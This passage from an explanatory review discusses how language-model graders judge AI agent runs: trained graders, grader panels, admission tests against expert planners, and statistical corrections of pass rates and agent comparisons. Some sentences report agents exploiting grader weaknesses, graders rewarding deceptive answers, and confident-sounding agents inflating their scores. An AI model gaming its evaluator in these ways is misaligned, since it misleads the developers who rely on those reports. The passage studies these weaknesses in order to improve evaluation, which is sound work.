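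Much of this change comes from the models grading more strictly. Sun and colleagues say that the reinforcement learning stage hardly affected how well the model separated good runs from bad ones and mainly shifted its errors from false passes to false fails. The same may be true of the training as a whole. The signal-detection measure d′, which does not change when only the threshold moves, fell from 2.5 to 2.2 for the smaller model on the full set and stayed at 2.1 for the larger one. These values assume normal distributions, and the smaller model's original value is uncertain because that model wrongly failed only about five successful runs. But they suggest that J rose largely because the original models had such extreme thresholds. If the original models could have produced a usable confidence score, a stricter cut-off on it might have achieved a similar result without training.

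The trained graders are still useful, especially because they are cheap. At list prices, OS-Shepherd-9B cost $1.36 to grade all 1,019 runs, compared with about $45 for GPT-5.5. Sun and colleagues estimate that even a modest reinforcement learning session for an agent needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $68 with the small grader and $2,300 with GPT-5.5. The greater strictness also carried over to benchmarks that had supplied no training data. On OSWorld and AndroidWorld, OS-Shepherd-9B caught far more failures than general-purpose Qwen models, including much larger ones.

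The trained models were still poor at detecting side effects, with balanced accuracies of 44.1% and 47.7%, below the 50% of a constant rating.

Language models used as labellers can also make the same errors as each other. If all the strong graders mislabel a failed run as a success, the run enters the training data with that label and trains the new grader to repeat the mistake. Discarding runs on which graders disagree does not remove these errors, and it leaves fewer difficult cases to learn from.

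An agent trained against OS-Shepherd could also learn to exploit its remaining weaknesses. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, graders that scored well on an ordinary test still rewarded models for deceptive answers. A developer using OS-Shepherd to train an agent should therefore have people check new runs throughout training.

### Panels of graders

Combining several graders works well if they make different mistakes. Suppose three graders are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. At least two will be right on 97.2% of runs (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1), so a majority vote would cut the error rate from 10% to 2.8%.

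Sun and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. Their best graders were about 90% accurate. A majority vote of the top three was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best grader and cost several times as much. The graders tended to fail on the same difficult runs, so a majority vote often could not correct a grader's mistake. Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar overlap in errors when models judged single rubric criteria.

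Using models from different developers made little difference. The average kappa between two graders was 0.73 when they came from the same model family and 0.71 when they did not.

Sun and colleagues also report that at least one grader in the pool was right on 99% of runs. This is only weak evidence that a better way of combining the verdicts could eliminate nearly all errors. If one grader passed every run and another failed every run, the pool would always contain a correct verdict, but there would be no way to tell which one it was.

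A panel can also require a unanimous vote to pass a run. This catches at least as many failures as the strictest member would alone, but it also fails every successful run that any member fails, so it mainly makes grading stricter. It still misses failed runs that all the members pass, which is a serious limitation when they share a tendency to believe the agent.

Disagreement among graders can be more useful than their vote. A team can accept unanimous verdicts and send disputed runs to a person, so human effort goes to runs where at least one grader must be wrong. The team also needs to check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts to estimate how often the whole panel is wrong.

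### Testing a grader before using it

Because the choice of model and prompt matters so much, a team should compare several graders on labelled examples before choosing one. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did this for MA-Bench, the benchmark of military planning briefs. Four trained planners each gave 190 verdicts on single rubric items, spread over ten briefs. The researchers set two conditions for admitting a grader:

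- Its kappa with the planners' majority verdict had to be at least as high as the planners' average kappa with one another, which was 0.43.
- Its F1 on fails had to be at least 0.80.

The planners had split two against two on 26 items, so the researchers tested the graders on the other 164. Only one of the five combinations of model and prompt passed.

| Grader | Kappa with the majority | F1 on fails | Admitted |
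|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6, strict prompt | 0.540 | 0.822 | Yes |
| gpt-5.6, softer prompt | 0.459 | 0.771 | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, strict prompt | 0.427 | 0.776 | No |
| gpt-5.5, strict prompt | 0.405 | 0.741 | No |
| Claude Opus 5, strict prompt | 0.339 | 0.663 | No |

Using both the kappa and F1 conditions makes sense. The planners' majority marked 66% of the items as failures, so a grader that failed every item would have an F1 of about 0.79, just below the F1 threshold, but a kappa of 0. The F1 condition excluded gpt-5.6 with the softer prompt, which met the kappa condition but missed or wrongly reported too many failures.

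The kappa condition is easier to meet than it seems because it compares the grader's agreement with a majority to the planners' agreement with individual colleagues. A majority is usually easier to agree with than an individual because it averages out personal mistakes. When the researchers compared gpt-5.6 with each planner separately, its average kappa was 0.40, slightly below the planners' 0.43. When they compared each planner with the majority of the other three, the planners' average kappa was 0.52, while the grader's kappa with the same majorities was 0.46. These results suggest that gpt-5.6 was slightly worse than a typical planner, although the sample is too small to be sure.

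The condition also gets easier to meet as the experts become less consistent. Im's two annotators agreed so weakly on policy compliance that a grader could meet it with very modest agreement. Poor agreement between experts is a reason to clarify the rubric before testing any grader on it.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues chose the strict prompt partly on the same sample they used to decide whether to accept the grader, which can make its results look better than they would on new items. They limited this risk by deciding in advance to base the choice on half of the items. The strict prompt had the higher kappa on that half (0.61 against 0.52) and on the full sample.

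A team grading agent transcripts could use the same test with some changes. It should set separate limits for false passes and false fails, because F1 does not show which error is more common. Safety and completion verdicts need separate tests, and the labelled sample must include enough violations to measure how many the grader misses. If the grader catches 18 of 20 violations, its true detection rate could be from about 70% to 97%.

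Even a grader that passes such a test may influence the results. The team can check for this by grading the runs again with a different model. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro regrade every brief. It was more lenient, but the two graders ranked the 16 main models in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.94). The choice of grader therefore affects the benchmark's absolute scores much more than its ranking.

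### Correcting a pass rate

An imperfect grader can still give a useful estimate of how often an agent succeeds, as long as its error rates are known. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a grader by its sensitivity, the share of real successes that it passes, and its specificity, the share of real failures that it fails. This sensitivity is a different measure from d′, which is also called sensitivity in signal detection theory.

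The grader's pass rate is made up of real successes that it correctly passes and real failures that it wrongly passes:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a lenient grader passes 70% of an agent's runs, with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.60. The agent's true success rate is then

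(0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.58, or about 52%

In 1,000 runs, about 517 would be real successes, of which the grader would pass 507. It would also pass 193 of the 483 failures, for a total of 700 passes. The correction estimates how many passes were wrong but can't identify which ones.

Sensitivity and specificity have to be estimated from a sample of runs that both people and the grader have judged, called a calibration set. Estimates from a small set are very uncertain. If the specificity of 0.60 came from 50 failed runs, of which the grader marked 30 as failed, its 95% interval would run from about 0.46 to 0.72. The corrected success rate could then range from 37% to 60%, even if the sensitivity and the observed rate were exact.

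The formula divides by J, so a weak grader increases the uncertainty in the corrected rate. An error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes 1.7 points in the corrected rate when J is 0.58, and about 12 points when J is 0.08, as with the induced rubric of Quinn and colleagues. If J is 0, no formula can recover the true rate.

The correction can also produce impossible results. With the same sensitivity and specificity, an observed pass rate of 35% would give a corrected rate of about −9%. A grader with a specificity of 0.60 passes 40% of failures, so even an agent that never succeeded should get a pass rate of about 40%. A much lower rate suggests that the calibration set does not represent the runs under test.

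The runs used for calibration can easily differ in difficulty from the runs being scored, and this can change a grader's error rates. GPT-4o recognised 69% of failures in Sun and colleagues' full test set but only 17% in the hard subset. A specificity measured on ordinary runs would therefore be far too high for a set of difficult ones. The safest calibration set is a random sample of the runs the developer wants to score.

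### When error rates differ between agents

The correction can make a comparison worse if a grader's error rates depend on which agent it is judging. Suppose two agents both succeed on half of their tasks. One describes its work plainly, and the grader catches 80% of its failures. The other sounds confident, and the grader catches only 60% of its failures. The grader passes 98% of both agents' successes.

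| | Confident agent | Plain agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Grader's pass rate | 69% | 59% | 10 points |
| Corrected with a shared specificity of 0.70 | 57% | 43% | 15 points |
| Corrected with each agent's own specificity | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The shared correction brings each agent's score closer to the truth but increases the false difference between them, because it divides the original difference by J. The example is invented, but GPT-4o's inflated score for the confident agent in *Gaming the Judge* shows that the problem occurs in practice.

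*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends against sharing a calibration set between models without a specific justification. It advises reporting sensitivity, specificity and J with confidence intervals, along with the difference in J between the models being compared. A large difference suggests that a shared correction is unsafe. When two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can make the wrong one appear better.

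However, a shared correction is justified only if the grader's sensitivity and specificity are each similar for the two agents. A small difference in J is not enough. For example, a grader with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.60 on one agent, and of 0.88 and 0.70 on another, has a J of 0.58 on both. If both agents succeed half the time, it will pass 69% of the first agent's runs but 59% of the second's.

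Separate calibration sets solve this problem in principle, but they require more labels and can still fail. In *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, Wang and colleagues used labels from a different set of tasks to estimate the grader's error rates for each of two web agents, then used those rates to correct each agent's scores. The grader, Astra, passed a run only if the record supported success. The benchmarks' programmed checks determined the correct outcomes. The rates below are calculated from the errors that Wang and colleagues report.

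| | Qwen2.5-VL | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed checks | 19.7% | 20.3% | 0.7 points |
| Grader, before correction | 13.2% | 14.5% | 1.3 points |
| Grader, after correction | 18.1% | 25.7% | 7.6 points |

The correction made each agent's score more accurate but made the difference between the scores much less accurate. Before the correction, the grader had scored both agents about six points too low, so the errors nearly cancelled in the difference. Afterwards, Qwen's score was 1.5 points too low and Claude's was 5.4 points too high, which put the difference off by 6.9 points.

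If the estimated error rates had been exactly right for these runs, both scores and the difference would have been correct. The example shows what can happen when the estimates are slightly off, but it is a single case. In some of the other settings that Wang and colleagues tested, the correction improved both the scores and the difference. A developer who wants to know which agent is better should therefore check the accuracy of the difference as well as that of each score.

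### Estimating the difference from paired labels

Wang and colleagues propose estimating the difference directly. They randomly sample 50 tasks that both agents attempted and obtain correct labels for both runs of each task, 100 labels in all. The grader judges every run on all 300 tasks.

For each labelled task, let Y be the true difference between the agents. It is 1 if only Claude succeeded, −1 if only Qwen succeeded and 0 if they had the same outcome. Let Z be the same difference according to the grader, available for all 300 tasks. The estimated lead is

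lead = Ȳₛ + β (Z̄ − Z̄ₛ)

Ȳₛ is the average of Y in the labelled sample, Z̄ₛ is the average of Z in the same sample, and Z̄ is the average of Z over all tasks.

The first term would be a valid estimate on its own, but a sample of 50 tasks may contain too many that suit one agent. The second term uses the grader to adjust for this. Suppose the labels on the sampled tasks give Claude a 14-point lead. The grader's scores put the lead at 12 points on those tasks but only 7 on the full set, which suggests the sample favours Claude. If β is 0.6, the estimate becomes 14 + 0.6 × (7 − 12), or 11 points.

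The weight β controls how much the grader's verdicts count. It is the slope of a regression of Y on Z in the labelled sample, so it is large when the grader's differences closely track the true ones and near 0 when they are unrelated. The 50 labelled pairs are enough to calculate it without a separate calibration set.

This method works even if the grader consistently favours one agent. A grader that adds 10 points to Claude's lead on every kind of task raises Z̄ and Z̄ₛ equally, so subtracting one from the other removes the bias. The grader only has to give some indication of which tasks favour which agent.

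Wang and colleagues tested the estimator by repeatedly drawing samples of 50 tasks from the 300, all of which human experts had already labelled. Across ten combinations of grader, screenshots and decision rule, the estimator's mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true lead) was 16.9% to 36.9% lower than when using the labelled sample alone. Achieving the same accuracy without the grader would have required about 58 to 72 labelled pairs, which is 8 to 22 more than the sample contained.

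The estimator also identified the better agent more often. Its 95% interval excluded a tie and favoured the better agent in about 48% to 62% of samples, compared with 41% with the labels alone. The intervals contained the true lead in 94.2% to 94.7% of samples, close to the intended 95%.

These gains are useful but modest. Claude's true lead by the experts' labels was 10.67 points, but in at least 38% of samples the method could not establish that Claude was ahead. The reported success rates imply a margin of error of roughly 9 to 11 points in either direction, compared with about 12 for the labels alone. Detecting a lead of two or three points would require many more than 50 labelled pairs.

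Fitting β to the sample was usually the best choice, but setting β to 1 was slightly more accurate in the two settings where Astra had to find support for success in the record. The estimator also improved on the labelled sample alone for every other pair of agents that Wang and colleagues examined, whether human experts or programmed checks supplied the correct outcomes.

The method measures only the uncertainty from labelling part of a fixed set of tasks, so it does not show how the two agents would compare on new kinds of tasks. It also cannot be used to determine what should count as success. The experts' labels and the programmed checks give very different figures for Claude's lead, and the estimator will approach the figure given by whichever labels it uses.
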